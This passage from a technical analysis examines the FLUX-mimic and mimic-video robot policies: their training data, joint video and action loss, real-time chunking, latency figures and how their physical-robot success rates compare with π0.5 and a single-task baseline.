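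LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, with ten tasks in each group and 50 demonstrations per task. mimic-video beat every other model in all three groups except OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA already trained on other robots' recordings, which did better at 96.9%. High LIBERO scores are weak evidence of how a policy will handle new situations. Mishra and colleagues tested three other policies with video backbones that averaged at least 97.6% on the familiar tasks. When the tasks combined known objects and destinations in new ways, none averaged more than 10.5%, while the published π0.5 reached 26.8%. The researchers left mimic-video out because each of its released models covers only one group of tasks.

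The physical tests are closer to what FLUX-mimic does. In one task, two robot arms with mimic's 16-joint hands had to pass a package from one hand to the other and put it on a conveyor belt. In the other, they had to put a tape measure in a box and move the box to the belt. Each task had its own model, with the decoder trained on 1 hour 33 minutes of demonstrations for the package and 2 hours 14 minutes for the tape measure. Pai and colleagues ran 54 rollouts per task, varying where the objects started.

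Here the differences are much too large to be due to chance, but camera views complicate the comparison. mimic-video's backbone accepts only one view, so both it and the VLA used a single camera overlooking the workspace, and the robot's hands often blocked that camera's view of the object. Adding wrist cameras to a third policy, a smaller one trained on a single task, raised its success rate from 11.0% to 42.6% with the tape measure and from 30.0% to 74.1% with the package.

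mimic-video still beat that policy without any wrist cameras, which is impressive. But developers usually give π0.5 several views, and a VLA with wrist cameras might have come much closer. The authors' VLA also lacked the published π0.5's extensive training on other robots. These choices make the comparison of backbones fairer, but they mean that the results do not show mimic-video beating π0.5 as a customer would use it.

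### The tenfold saving and its cost

The claim that video-action models need a tenth as much data as VLAs comes from experiments on the LIBERO benchmark. Pai and colleagues trained both decoders on progressively smaller sets of demonstrations. With 10% of the demonstrations, about five per task, mimic-video matched the best result the VLA's decoder achieved with any amount of data. With one demonstration per task, it still succeeded in 77% of attempts.

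The saving applies only to demonstrations with recorded actions. The smaller sets were used to train the decoder, after the backbone had already adapted to robot video. A company starting on a new task might still need to film it many times, though without recording actions. The saving would also have been smaller in a comparison with a VLA that had more prior robot training. Chisari and colleagues treat the saving as a result from simulation and test for it again on physical robots.

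mimic-video also needed about half as many training updates as the VLA, but each update cost far more. On LIBERO, one update took 3.8 petaFLOPs, or 3.8 million billion arithmetic operations, against 55 teraFLOPs for the VLA. That is about 69 times as much, so even with half the updates, training the decoder took roughly 35 times the computing. The backbone's size can't be the reason, since the VLA's is larger. The likely cause is the long stretch of video that mimic-video processes for every example.

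Pai and colleagues consider this a good trade because computing power is easier to buy than expert demonstrations. That is probably true for a factory that has to stop a station or set aside scarce parts to record each hour of demonstrations. A laboratory with plenty of recordings and few processors might reasonably choose the VLA.

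## Collecting factory data and training FLUX-mimic

mimic-video learned to handle packages and a tape measure. FLUX-mimic had to work with car parts, so Chisari and colleagues began by looking for suitable jobs in car factories.

### Choosing the tasks

The researchers examined manual work at car manufacturing sites and listed about 40 candidate tasks. They then filtered the list by criteria that included how much dexterity a task needs, how heavy the parts are and whether the robot's arms can reach everything. The final collection covers 31 tasks in five categories:

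- Cabling: routing a flexible cable through a rigid structure and fixing it at several points, while the rest of the cable keeps changing shape.
- Soft-body manipulation: gripping and placing foams, gaskets and other parts that deform on contact.
- Insertion: fitting a rigid part into a rigid fixture with little clearance, often from only one direction.
- Assembly: joining two or more rigid parts, for example with a snap fit or screws.
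- Kitting: picking parts from a jumbled bin and placing them in assigned slots.

A task can belong to more than one category. Four of the tasks later served as benchmarks. In one, soft part kitting, the robot picks foam strut covers from a bin and lines them up in a row of slots. The other three are mounting a control unit on an aluminium bracket, inserting a control unit into a fixture, and clipping a cable to a door panel.

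The filter removed jobs that the robots could not physically do, so a high success rate on the remaining tasks is weak evidence about manual car work as a whole. The criteria named in the paper also concern what a robot can do, not whether automating a task would save money.

### Recording robots and people

Operators recorded demonstrations on two platforms, each with two arms. One has Franka arms with dexterous hands, and the other has Trossen arms with two-finger grippers. Each platform has a fixed camera and a camera on each wrist.

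People also recorded themselves doing the work by hand. They wore gloves with wrist cameras and a third camera on the torso, which gave roughly the same three views as the robots' cameras. The similar views should help the backbone connect what a human hand does with what a robot hand will do later. But these recordings contain no robot commands, so they can only train the video model.

mimic has since presented a more ambitious device. Its Wearable U1 is an exoskeleton whose movements mechanically match those of the company's M1 hand, and it has touch sensors as well as a wrist camera. "Fundamentally, robot teleoperation just does not scale," Gravert told eWeek. If such a device also captured finger positions that the robot hand could copy, it could supply some of the action data that the camera gloves lack.

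The industrial collection contains 55,217 episodes, or recorded attempts at a task, totaling 295.8 hours. An average episode lasts about 19 seconds. Teleoperation supplied 40,098 episodes (218.9 hours) across 20 tasks. The gloves supplied the other 15,119 (76.8 hours), some of them from 11 tasks that nobody recorded on a robot. The four benchmark tasks have by far the most data, with 32 hours for soft part kitting on the Franka platform alone.

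Hours are only a rough measure of what a policy can learn from a dataset. In *mimic-one*, the company's 2025 work on a single robot hand, operators varied the starting positions in every episode, added unrelated objects to about half of them and changed the table, background or lighting roughly every 100 episodes. The operator marked each episode as a success or failure, and a second person removed shaky grasps and erratic movements. After training a first policy, the team put the robot into its most common failure positions and recorded how to recover from them. With the full procedure, the robot succeeded at picking up bread 93.3% of the time. Without the filtering, the varied settings or the recovery recordings, it succeeded at most 56.7% of the time.

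Chisari and colleagues do not describe a comparable procedure for the car parts. Black Forest Labs reports that the robot grasps again after missing a part, and attributes this to the backbone's knowledge of the world because, it argues, no set of demonstrations can cover every failure. But if mimic kept its earlier practice of recording recoveries, some of this behaviour may come from the demonstrations.

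### Which recordings train which part

Pretraining of the video backbone used all 295.8 hours, including the video of the benchmark tasks. These hours are well under 1% of the hundreds of thousands of hours of manipulation video in FLUX 3's training, but they are the closest to what the robot had to do in the tests. Their influence also depends on how often they were sampled during training, which the paper does not report.

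| Recordings | Video pretraining | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves with cameras, 76.8 hours | Yes | No |
| Teleoperation, four benchmark tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Teleoperation, 16 other tasks | Yes | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the paper describes the policy's training data in two different ways. The caption to its chart of recorded hours mentions only the benchmark tasks as additional material for policy training. But according to the description of methods in the benchmark comparison, the policy is trained on the "industrial pretraining dataset", which would also include robot actions from the other tasks.

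The difference matters for the comparison with π0.5, which the researchers adapted using only the benchmark tasks. If the second account is right, FLUX-mimic had trained to control the same robots on more kinds of factory work, which could explain part of its lead. A separate experiment with different amounts of data avoids this problem, because every policy in it trained on the same demonstrations of one task. But FLUX-mimic's backbone had already been trained on video of that task, so MoveTheNeedle.news treats how much training a completely new job would need as an open question.

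### An action expert connected to every layer

FLUX-mimic's backbone receives the written instruction, five past frames and noise in place of the next eight frames. At five frames per second, those eight frames cover 1.6 seconds, slightly more than the 1.3 seconds of the action chunk. mimic-video's forecast covered about 11 seconds. A shorter forecast takes less computation and leaves less room for error, but it probably contains little about how a 20-second task should end. To choose the next slot for a foam cover, the policy has to rely mostly on the instruction and the slots already filled.

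The action expert has as many layers as the backbone, and each layer attends to the features from the corresponding backbone layer. Attention is a standard neural-network operation that calculates how relevant each feature is to the action the expert is producing, then averages the features, weighted by relevance.

| | mimic-video | FLUX-mimic (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Features used for actions | Layer 19 | Every layer |
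| Backbone during policy training | Frozen | Trained with the action expert |
| Training targets in that stage | Actions | Actions and video |
| Predicted video | 56 frames, about 11 seconds | 8 frames, 1.6 seconds |
| Action chunk on physical robots | 45 actions, 3 seconds | 20 actions, 1.3 seconds |

In mimic-video, Pai and colleagues had to find the best layer by trial and error, and suggested that a model should ideally learn which layer to use. Connecting every layer comes close to that, because training can determine how much the expert uses each one. Different layers may also give the expert different kinds of information, such as the exact position of an edge from one and the likely movement of a part from another.

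FLUX-mimic has to run its whole backbone because it needs features from the last layer as well as earlier ones, whereas mimic-video can stop at layer 19 when it works from pure noise. Chisari and colleagues did not test a single-layer version, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of FLUX-mimic's performance comes from the extra connections.

The other large change is training the backbone along with the expert. In July, Black Forest Labs reported that FLUX-mimic beat earlier VLAs even with a frozen backbone, and did better still when the backbone was also trained. Unlike freezing, training the backbone can damage what it learned earlier, but keeping video prediction as a training target should limit that damage.

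### The joint loss

The training loss for the policy has two terms:

L_policy = L_action + λ_video · L_video, with λ_video = 1

L_action and L_video are ordinary flow-matching losses. L_action is the average squared error in the predicted velocity of the actions, and L_video is the same error for the compressed future video. Self-Flow's feature-prediction term does not appear in the loss, so Self-Flow affects the policy only through the backbone's earlier training.

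During training, an error in the predicted actions can change both the expert and the backbone, because the expert reads the backbone's features. An error in the predicted video changes the backbone directly and affects the expert only through the features it receives. The backbone therefore has to learn features that help with control while still being able to predict the scene.

The video and action losses can have unequal influence even when their weights are equal. If the average video error is nine times the action error, video makes up 90% of the loss. Chisari and colleagues used λ_video = 1 in every run except one, where they switched the video loss off, so they did not establish that 1 is the best value.

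### Two noise schedules

For each training example, the researchers draw separate noise levels for video and actions, as in mimic-video. Both schedules favour noisy examples but have different shapes.

The video schedule starts from the logit-normal distribution. To draw from it, a computer takes a random number *z* from a bell curve and converts it to a noise level between 0 and 1:

t = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

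This rarely produces values close to 0 or 1. The scarcity near 1 is a problem for FLUX-mimic, because the robot runs only one denoising step on its future video, and that step starts from pure noise. Chefer and colleagues had already noted that the distribution almost vanishes at high noise levels. The plateau-logit-normal schedule fixes this by keeping the probability constant above the peak *t\**:

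p(t) ∝ p_ln(t) if t ≤ t\*, and p_ln(t\*) if t > t\*

Here p_ln is the original logit-normal distribution. The paper does not give the centre and width of FLUX-mimic's bell curve, so the following estimates use the centre that Chefer and colleagues chose for their video models and a width of 1. The peak is then at about 0.86. The original distribution would produce a noise level above 0.99 about once in 4,500 examples, and the plateau version about once in 44.

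The action schedule comes from π0.5, and mimic-video used it in an equivalent form:

b ~ Beta(1.5, 1), t = 0.999 · b + 0.001

The probability density of the noise level *t* rises roughly in proportion to the square root of *t*. About 65% of examples have a noise level above 0.5, and about 3% are below 0.1.

Chisari and colleagues do not explain why they chose different schedules, but the two networks are used differently when the robot runs. The action expert removes all the noise from its chunk, so it needs training at every noise level. It needs extra training at high noise because those steps determine which movement the robot makes, such as which foam cover it picks up. The backbone never reaches the later stages of denoising on the robot, so it benefits most from training near pure noise.

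In many training examples, the expert still gets more information about the future than it will have on the robot. The plateau reduces this mismatch, but less than Zhou and colleagues' method, which sets half the examples to pure noise.

### Learning rates

The learning rate determines how far each training update moves a network's weights. It is 0.0003 for the action expert and 0.0001 for the backbone. The expert's rate is higher because it starts without any training in robot control, whereas large updates to the backbone could damage the abilities it gained in earlier training.

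The researchers also apply weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at each update and can stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. They set it to 0.1 for the expert and zero for the backbone, because decay would gradually shrink the backbone's pretrained weights. Both learning rates rise over the first 1,000 updates and then stay constant. Each update uses 256 examples.

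Training continues until the policy stops improving. The paper does not give the number of updates, the hardware or the total computing time, so another team could reproduce the settings but could not estimate the cost of training. Franka and Trossen each have their own model, which learns all the benchmark tasks on that platform and uses the instruction to tell them apart.

### One example from recording to loss

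Suppose an operator has recorded the robot placing a foam strut cover in its slot. Training picks a moment just before the fingers close on the cover and proceeds as follows:

1. Take the five frames up to that moment, the next eight frames, the robot's position, the next 20 actions and the instruction, which tells the robot to fill the middle row from left to right with the yellow side down.
2. Compress the video and rescale the actions to a standard range.
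3. Draw a noise level for each, say 0.9 for the video and 0.6 for the actions.
4. Mix noise into the eight future frames and the 20 actions. The past frames stay clean.
5. Run the backbone once. It predicts the velocity of the future video, and each of its layers supplies features to the matching layer of the expert.
6. Run the expert, which predicts the velocity of the actions.
7. Compare both predictions with the true velocities, add the two losses and update both networks.

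For example, suppose one rescaled action value is 0.3 and its noise is −0.5. The expert receives 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.18, and the correct velocity is −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8. If the expert predicts −0.7, the squared error is 0.01.

If one number in the compressed video is 0.5 and its noise is 1.2, the backbone receives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.13, and the correct velocity is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. If the backbone predicts 0.4, the squared error is 0.09. Training averages the squared errors separately for each kind of number, then adds the two averages. If the averages equaled these two errors, the loss would be 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

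The policy therefore learns from both the commands, which show how the operator moved the robot, and the future frames, which show what happened to the foam. Glove recordings could also provide such frames, but Chisari and colleagues use those recordings only in pretraining.

### Does the video loss help?

To test whether predicting video during policy training improves control, the researchers trained a second version of FLUX-mimic with λ_video set to 0, which removes the video loss. Both versions started from the same pretrained backbone, continued to train it and used the full training dataset. On soft part kitting with the Franka robot, the version with the video loss succeeded in 20 of 20 rollouts, compared with 13 of 20 for the version without it.

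Luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. There were seven failures in 40 rollouts, all from the version without the video loss. If both versions were equally good, the probability of all seven falling on that side would be

C(20, 7) / C(40, 7) = 77,520 / 18,643,560 ≈ 0.4%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Counting an equally lopsided result in the other direction doubles this to 0.8%.

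The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction. Twenty successes in 20 rollouts are compatible with a true success rate of about 84% to nearly 100%, and 13 in 20 with a rate of about 43% to 82%. The 35-point difference could plausibly be as small as 12 points or as large as 57. A separate FLUX-mimic model trained only on this task, also with the full 32 hours, succeeded in 92.5% of 40 rollouts, so the perfect score may slightly overstate the true success rate.

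These calculations cover chance variation between rollouts, but not between training runs. Two runs with identical settings can produce policies of different quality because they start from different random weights and process the examples in a different order. The paper reports one result for each version. Several runs of each would show whether the video loss helps reliably.

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the result more credible with a similar test on another robot model, which has an open 5-billion-parameter video backbone and a 1-billion-parameter action expert. Removing the video loss lowered average success from 91.8% to 83.8% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of about 50 two-armed tasks, and from 97.6% to 93.5% on LIBERO. These averages come from thousands of simulated attempts, so chance affects them far less than it affects results from 20 rollouts. On a towel-folding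 task with a physical robot, the version without the video loss succeeded in 10% of attempts, far below the versions that kept it.

But the benefit varied widely between tasks. In RoboTwin's uncluttered scenes, removing the video loss cut success at handing over a block from 95% to 58% but raised success at placing bread in a skillet from 90% to 98%. One kitting task therefore can't show how much the video loss helps FLUX-mimic with cables or control units.

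It is also unclear whether the video loss helps by preserving what the backbone had already learned or by adding something new about the parts in the demonstrations. A third version with a frozen backbone would help distinguish these explanations. If it did as well as the version with the video loss, preservation would be the more likely explanation, and a lower learning rate for the backbone might achieve much the same. Results from Fast-WAM can't answer the question, because its backbone had no separate training stage on robot video. FLUX-mimic's backbone had already trained on video of the kitting task, so one might have expected it to gain less from training on that video again.

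The result also shows that video pretraining alone was not enough, at least for soft part kitting. Without the video loss, FLUX-mimic scored 65% on this task, no better than the two rival policies in the benchmark (70% and 75%), although its backbone had the same pretraining as before. The training that followed had to preserve or extend what the model had learned. Developers can add the video loss without recording more data, since every demonstration already includes the frames that follow.

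## Running the model fast enough to control a robot

Seals keep sagging and conveyors moving while FLUX-mimic computes a movement, so the robot always acts on slightly outdated camera images. The age of the images depends on how long the computation takes and how many actions the robot carries out before it uses new ones.

### One control cycle

With the settings that Chisari and colleagues report, each cycle runs as follows:

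1. Take the five most recent camera frames, which span 0.8 seconds, along with the instruction and the robot's current position.
2. Compress the frames into the form the backbone works with.
3. Run the backbone for one denoising step, with noise in place of the next eight frames.
4. Run the action expert for several denoising steps, which turn random noise into a chunk of 20 actions.
5. Carry out eight of the actions, then switch to a newer chunk.

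At 15 actions per second, each action lasts 67 milliseconds (ms), so the chunk covers 1.33 seconds and the eight actions take 0.53.

The robot arms need commands more often than that, at 30 per second on the Franka platform and 100 on the Trossen. The paper lists "nearest-neighbor selection" for Franka and linear interpolation for Trossen, which probably means Franka repeats each action until the next one is due, while Trossen moves between actions in small, even steps. The extra commands make the motion finer on both platforms but add no new information from the cameras.

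In July, Black Forest Labs reported a reaction time of 101 ms for the whole robot system. At 15 actions per second, that is about 1.5 actions, or two when rounded up. The November paper gives no latency, so the timings below assume that the later version runs at about the same speed.

### Pauses and jerks

The simplest way to handle the delay is to stop the robot while the model computes the next chunk. With these figures, the robot would move for 0.53 seconds and then wait for 0.10, so it would stand still about 16% of the time. The pauses would also expose the policy to motion it had never trained on, because the operators did not stop this often when they recorded the demonstrations.

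Starting the computation early avoids the pauses but can cause jerks. Suppose the current chunk moves the hand towards a foam cover on the left of the bin, and the next chunk, computed from slightly newer images, moves it towards one on the right. Either plan is good, but switching between them partway makes the arm change direction suddenly. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that these jerks also occur when the robot waits between chunks, and that computing during motion makes them worse.

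Averaging the two chunks reduces the jump but may send the hand to a point between the covers. When researchers at Physical Intelligence added 100 ms of delay to a real robot that averaged its chunks, the arms oscillated so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

### Real-time chunking

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), the source of that test, proposed real-time chunking instead. The method freezes the next few actions of the old chunk, which the robot will carry out regardless, and generates a new chunk that continues from them. The paper compares this to inpainting, in which an image generator fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings.

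With a delay of two actions, FLUX-mimic's schedule would look like this:

| Time | Computer | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Takes new images and starts a chunk | Carries out two more actions from the old chunk |
| 0.13 s | Has finished the chunk | Continues with the new chunk's third action |
| 0.53 s | Takes new images and starts the next chunk | Keeps following the current chunk |
| 0.67 s | Has finished the next chunk | Switches to it |

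The original method works on an already trained policy. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and nudges it closer, using weights to set how strongly each action is pulled toward the old chunk. The weight is 1 for frozen actions, smaller for later actions in the overlap because the robot can still change them, and 0 for actions beyond the end of the old chunk. In a 20-action chunk with the timing above, the first two actions would have a weight of 1, the next ten would have weights falling from about 0.78 to 0.005, and the last eight would have a weight of 0.

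Black, Galliker and Levine tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They measured how much of a task the robot completed per unit of time. Adding 100 or 200 ms of delay did not reduce this rate with real-time chunking, but steadily reduced it when the robot paused between chunks. The robot also finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking even not counting the pauses, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes.

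The nudging takes extra computation, which raised π0.5's latency from 76 to 97 ms. FLUX-mimic uses a later version that avoids this cost, introduced by Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*. It teaches the policy to continue from frozen actions during training:

1. Draw a random delay of *d* actions.
2. Leave the first *d* actions of the recorded chunk clean and mix noise into the rest.
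3. Give the network the noise level of each action, so that it can tell which ones are frozen.
4. Train it only on its errors in the noisy actions.

In the notation used earlier, with actions numbered from 1, action *i* has the noise level

τᵢ = 0 if i ≤ d, and τᵢ = τ if i > d

and the loss averages the squared velocity errors over the actions with i > d.

On a physical robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two versions had similar success rates and speeds. The training-time version had an average latency of 108 ms, compared with 135 ms for the original. In simulation, it did better with delays of two or more actions and very slightly worse with shorter ones. FLUX-mimic's delay of about 1.5 actions is close to the point where the two versions perform equally, so mimic would probably benefit mainly from the saved computing time.

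Developers have to choose the range of delays before training. Black, Ren and colleagues trained their physical robot for delays of up to 200 ms. Chisari and colleagues do not give FLUX-mimic's range. The range would matter to a factory considering a slower graphics card, because a delay outside it could require retraining.

The training-time version also uses only the frozen actions, so it has no equivalent of the gradually falling weights that discourage changing plan later in the chunk. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores a similar effect by adding a group of actions that the old chunk influences but does not fix.

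Too much continuity can also be a problem. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) reports that real-time chunking can produce a narrower range of actions than the original policy when the demonstrated actions depend on more than the current situation. For example, an operator who has just failed to pull one foam cover free may reach for another, even though the bin looks the same. The frozen actions show which plan is under way, so a policy that has learned to continue from them may stick with a plan it should abandon.

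Both of FLUX-mimic's rivals in the November tests also used real-time chunking, so its lead does not come from smoother execution of this kind.

### How quickly the robot reacts

Real-time chunking guarantees that the robot always has a next action. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) stresses that this guarantee is separate from how quickly the robot responds to a change or how smoothly it moves.

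In the schedule above, if a part slips just before the computer takes new images, the robot can respond 0.13 seconds later. If the part slips just after, the robot follows its old plan for about 0.67 seconds, until the next chunk takes over. The average delay is 0.4 seconds, around four times the advertised 101 ms, which is best understood as the delay of a single pass through the system.

mimic could shorten the wait by computing new chunks more often. A pass that takes 101 ms could start every two actions instead of every eight, which would cut the longest wait to about 0.27 seconds. In simulation, Black, Galliker and Levine found that real-time chunking always did better when the robot carried out fewer actions from each chunk. Chisari and colleagues do not explain why they chose eight.

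Reaction time also differs from cycle time, the time a station takes to finish one part. All About Industries' *ETH Spin-Off Brings AI-Assisted Fine Motor Skills to Audi Production* suggests that 101 ms allows FLUX-mimic to meet the strict cycle times of production lines. But a robot can react in a tenth of a second and still take too long per part if it moves slowly or needs several attempts at a grasp.

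### What the speed figures measure

The published figures for FLUX-mimic and mimic-video cover different parts of the system and different hardware:

| System | What was timed | Processor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-mimic | Backbone, from input to features | RTX 5090 | Under 80 ms |
| FLUX-mimic | Reaction time of the whole robot system | RTX 5090 | 101 ms |
| mimic-video | Generating one action chunk | H200 | 470 ms |
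| mimic-video | Generating one action chunk | RTX 4090 | 1.3 s |

The RTX 4090 and 5090 are successive generations of NVIDIA's top desktop graphics card, and the H200 is a data-centre processor. The drop from 1.3 seconds to 101 ms looks like a thirteenfold improvement, but much of it could come from changes other than a better backbone.

Video length is an obvious factor. The November version of FLUX-mimic processes 13 frames, while mimic-video processes 61. But mimic-video uses one camera and FLUX-mimic's robots have three, so if FLUX-mimic uses all three views, it processes 39 images in total compared with mimic-video's 61. Image resolution also affects computation, but the companies have not published it for FLUX-mimic.

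Other differences favour mimic-video. It stops at the backbone's 19th layer, whereas FLUX-mimic needs features from every layer. FLUX-mimic's 101 ms also includes delays between the sensors, model and motors, which the mimic-video figures leave out. FLUX-mimic's speed is therefore an engineering achievement, but the figures don't show how much of it came from the backbone, the shorter forecast, the newer card or better software.

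Software optimisation alone can make a model run much faster. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX Pi0.5/GR00T N1.6/1.7*, an independent developer reports running π0.5 in 17.58 ms on an RTX 5090 with hand-written GPU code. That is less than a quarter of the 80 ms limit given for FLUX-mimic's backbone alone. The comparison is rough because the two systems may process different numbers and sizes of images, but it suggests that a video backbone still takes longer to run than a well-optimised VLA.

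The acceptable latency also depends on the length of the chunk. On an RTX 4090, mimic-video takes 1.3 seconds to compute the next chunk, less than half of the three seconds each chunk lasts, so Pai and colleagues consider it usable. The same latency would take up almost all of FLUX-mimic's 1.33-second chunk. A longer chunk can keep the robot moving while a slow model computes, but the robot then acts on old images for longer.

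### Fewer layers for the same ability

Black Forest Labs attributes part of the speed to Self-Flow. It argues that a model with better-organised features needs fewer parameters to be equally capable, so mimic can use a smaller backbone. The number of layers affects speed most, because a graphics card can spread the calculations within a layer across thousands of small processors but has to run the layers one after another.

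In FLUX-mimic's November design, removing layers from the backbone shrinks the action expert too. If the expert took five denoising steps, removing one backbone layer would also save five passes through an expert layer.

The company supports its argument with a chart of CLIP scores after one million training steps. A CLIP score measures how well generated images or video match their text descriptions. If a shallow Self-Flow model scores as well as a deeper ordinary one, that supports the claim for generation, but the shallow model could still lose information that a robot needs and the score doesn't measure, such as the exact position of a connector. A more direct test would compare robot success with shallow and deep backbones, trained with and without Self-Flow, at the same latency. The company has not published such a test for FLUX-mimic. It reports that FLUX 3 Action runs up to 3.95 times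 faster than the previous best open model on its benchmark, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of Self-Flow.

### Running on site

FLUX-mimic runs on a single RTX 5090 at the factory and needs no permanent cloud connection, according to All About Industries. Camera images of unreleased parts and production processes can therefore stay in the building while the robot works. The station can also keep working if the internet fails, and outside network traffic does not affect the model's response time.

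Speed alone is a weaker reason to avoid remote computing. Physical Intelligence ran π0.5 over a local network, which added only 10 to 20 ms, and real-time chunking still worked well when the researchers added 100 to 200 ms to imitate larger models or a distant data centre. An extra 200 ms would raise FLUX-mimic's delay to about 4.5 actions, still fewer than the eight it carries out from each chunk. However, the robot would react later, and a widely varying network delay would be harder to plan for.

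"No permanent connection" doesn't rule out occasional connections. mimic might still need to install updates. Training a new version also takes far more computing power than a single desktop graphics card has, so recordings used for training might leave the site.

### Contacts that may need faster force control

Some contacts change too quickly for a camera-based policy to manage alone. If a robot is lowering a control unit into a fixture at 20 mm per second and the unit catches on the rim, the arm would travel another 2 mm in 101 ms, or 13 mm in the longest wait of 0.67 seconds, if nothing else stopped it. Foam can absorb a couple of millimetres, but the force between two rigid parts can rise sharply within a fraction of a millimetre.

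Robots usually handle this with a separate, much faster controller that measures force or motor effort and lets the arm give way, somewhat like a spring. FLUX-mimic would then set where the arm pushes, and the faster controller would limit how hard. Chisari and colleagues do not describe such a controller or list force measurements among the model's inputs, but they do cite work that combines camera images with force and torque measurements to insert connectors.

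Tight insertions, snap fits and screws are most likely to need fast force feedback into the model. A camera may not show that a screw has started at an angle or that a clip still needs a firm push to close, and the hand often blocks the view. Laying a foam cover in an open slot tolerates more error. FLUX-mimic completed most of its rigid insertions on the Franka robot, so this feedback is not essential for every tight fit, but the test results count completed tasks and don't include how hard the robot pressed on the parts.

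Adding force control also changes what happens when the next chunk is late. A robot that follows position commands can hold still. One that receives only force commands has no position to hold, as Black, Galliker and Levine point out about their simulated tasks, so it keeps pushing and the part may move. A factory that combines the two would need the fast controller to keep the contact safe even when FLUX-mimic misses a deadline.

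## Measuring success and the amount of practice needed

FLUX-mimic's published success rates come from two rounds of tests on physical robots. With the July announcement, mimic released a few figures. In November, Chisari and colleagues reported a larger evaluation covering four tasks, two kinds of robot and six amounts of training data.

### The July figures

In July, mimic tested a preview version of FLUX-mimic on a kitting task with soft parts. Mimic reported 95% success for FLUX-mimic, compared with 55% for an adapted π0.5 and 70% for a flow-matching policy trained heavily on that task alone. The fullest account of the test comes from Air Street Press, whose publisher has invested in Black Forest Labs. According to that account, π0.5 trained on the same mix of data as FLUX-mimic, and FLUX-mimic had no extra training specific to the kitting task.

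The 95% that All About Industries describes as performance "out of the box" doesn't mean that the robot could do the job without practice. A model that skips the final round of training on one task may still have been trained on demonstrations of that task in the general training mix.

It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Black Forest Labs' benchmark chart shows each model's median success rate across 20 autonomous trials. If each trial could only succeed or fail, the median would almost always be 0% or 100%, so the chart makes more sense if trials were scored for partial success, such as the share of slots the robot filled. If the 95% is a median of such scores, it means that half the trials scored at least 95%, not that 19 of the 20 succeeded completely.

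mimic also tested both models with a frozen backbone. π0.5 then never completed the task, while FLUX-mimic "remained competitive", in Air Street Press' words. Black Forest Labs goes further and reports that the frozen version outperformed earlier VLAs. This is the most direct evidence that the video model's features are useful to a robot, because the decoder had to work with the features as they were.

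But the frozen FLUX 3 backbone may have already trained on the factory task. The November version's backbone trained on video of the kitting task before policy training began. If the July backbone did too, its features were already adapted to the foam, the bin and the slots when mimic froze it. π0.5's backbone had no such training, and most of its earlier robot training involved two-finger grippers. Freezing therefore put π0.5 at a disadvantage for reasons beyond having started from still images. A cleaner test would freeze FLUX 3 before it trained on any of mimic's recordings. Chisari and colleagues did not repeat the frozen comparison in November.

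### The November tests

The November evaluation used the four benchmark tasks: control unit assembly, fixture insertion, soft part kitting and cable routing. For fixture insertion, the robot first has to place the fixture on a jig. For cable routing, it has to press the cable into three clips.

The Franka robot with dexterous hands attempted all four. The Trossen robot with two-finger grippers attempted the two control-unit tasks.

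A rollout counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. If the robot was stuck on one stage for 30 seconds, the researchers stopped it and recorded a failure. They ran each model 20 times per task, or 18 times for cable routing, spread evenly over five or six starting arrangements of the parts.

Chisari and colleagues do not state the final criterion for each task, such as how far out of line a foam cover may sit. Details like this can change a result. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two judged the attempt a failure and the third a success.

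The researchers compared FLUX-mimic with two other models. The first was π0.5, whose released general version they fine-tuned on the benchmark tasks. The dexterous hands have more joints than π0.5 normally controls, so on Franka the researchers gave it a new input and output layer for actions, trained from scratch. The second was a much simpler flow-matching policy that combines CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, with a network that predicts actions. The researchers trained a separate copy of this policy for each task, while FLUX-mimic and π0.5 each used one model for all the tasks on a given robot.

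| Franka with dexterous hands | FLUX-mimic | π0.5 | Single-task policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit assembly | 85% (17/20) | 0% (0/20) | 50% (10/20) |
| Fixture insertion | 85% (17/20) | 30% (6/20) | 35% (7/20) |
| Soft part kitting | 100% (20/20) | 75% (15/20) | 70% (14/20) |
| Cable routing | 61.1% (11/18) | 5.6% (1/18) | 55.6% (10/18) |
| Average of the four tasks | 82.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |

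The single-task policy was a stronger baseline than π0.5, which beat it only at kitting, and by a single rollout. FLUX-mimic's 30-point average lead over the single-task policy, which is still impressive, is therefore a better measure of its benefit on dexterous hands than its 55-point lead over π0.5.

π0.5's zero on control unit assembly also hides some competence. It placed the metal piece and picked up the control unit, but then failed to fit the unit precisely. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a similar example with a robot that had to flip and serve a pancake. One policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts, but completed the whole task in only four. An engineer would want to know this, because a policy that fails at the last step needs different work from one that can't grasp the part.

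Cable routing was FLUX-mimic's hardest task, perhaps partly because the robot has to close three clips. It closed all three in about 61% of rollouts, which is the rate expected if it closed each clip 85% of the time and the clips were independent.

### Which leads could be luck

FLUX-mimic succeeded at cable routing in 11 of 18 rollouts, and the single-task policy succeeded in 10 of 18. If both policies had the same true success rate of 58%, their totals would still differ about 87% of the time, and FLUX-mimic would lead in half of those cases. A lead of one success therefore gives almost no information about which policy is better at the task. Eighteen rollouts each are also too few to reveal even a fairly large gap, so either policy could be considerably better.

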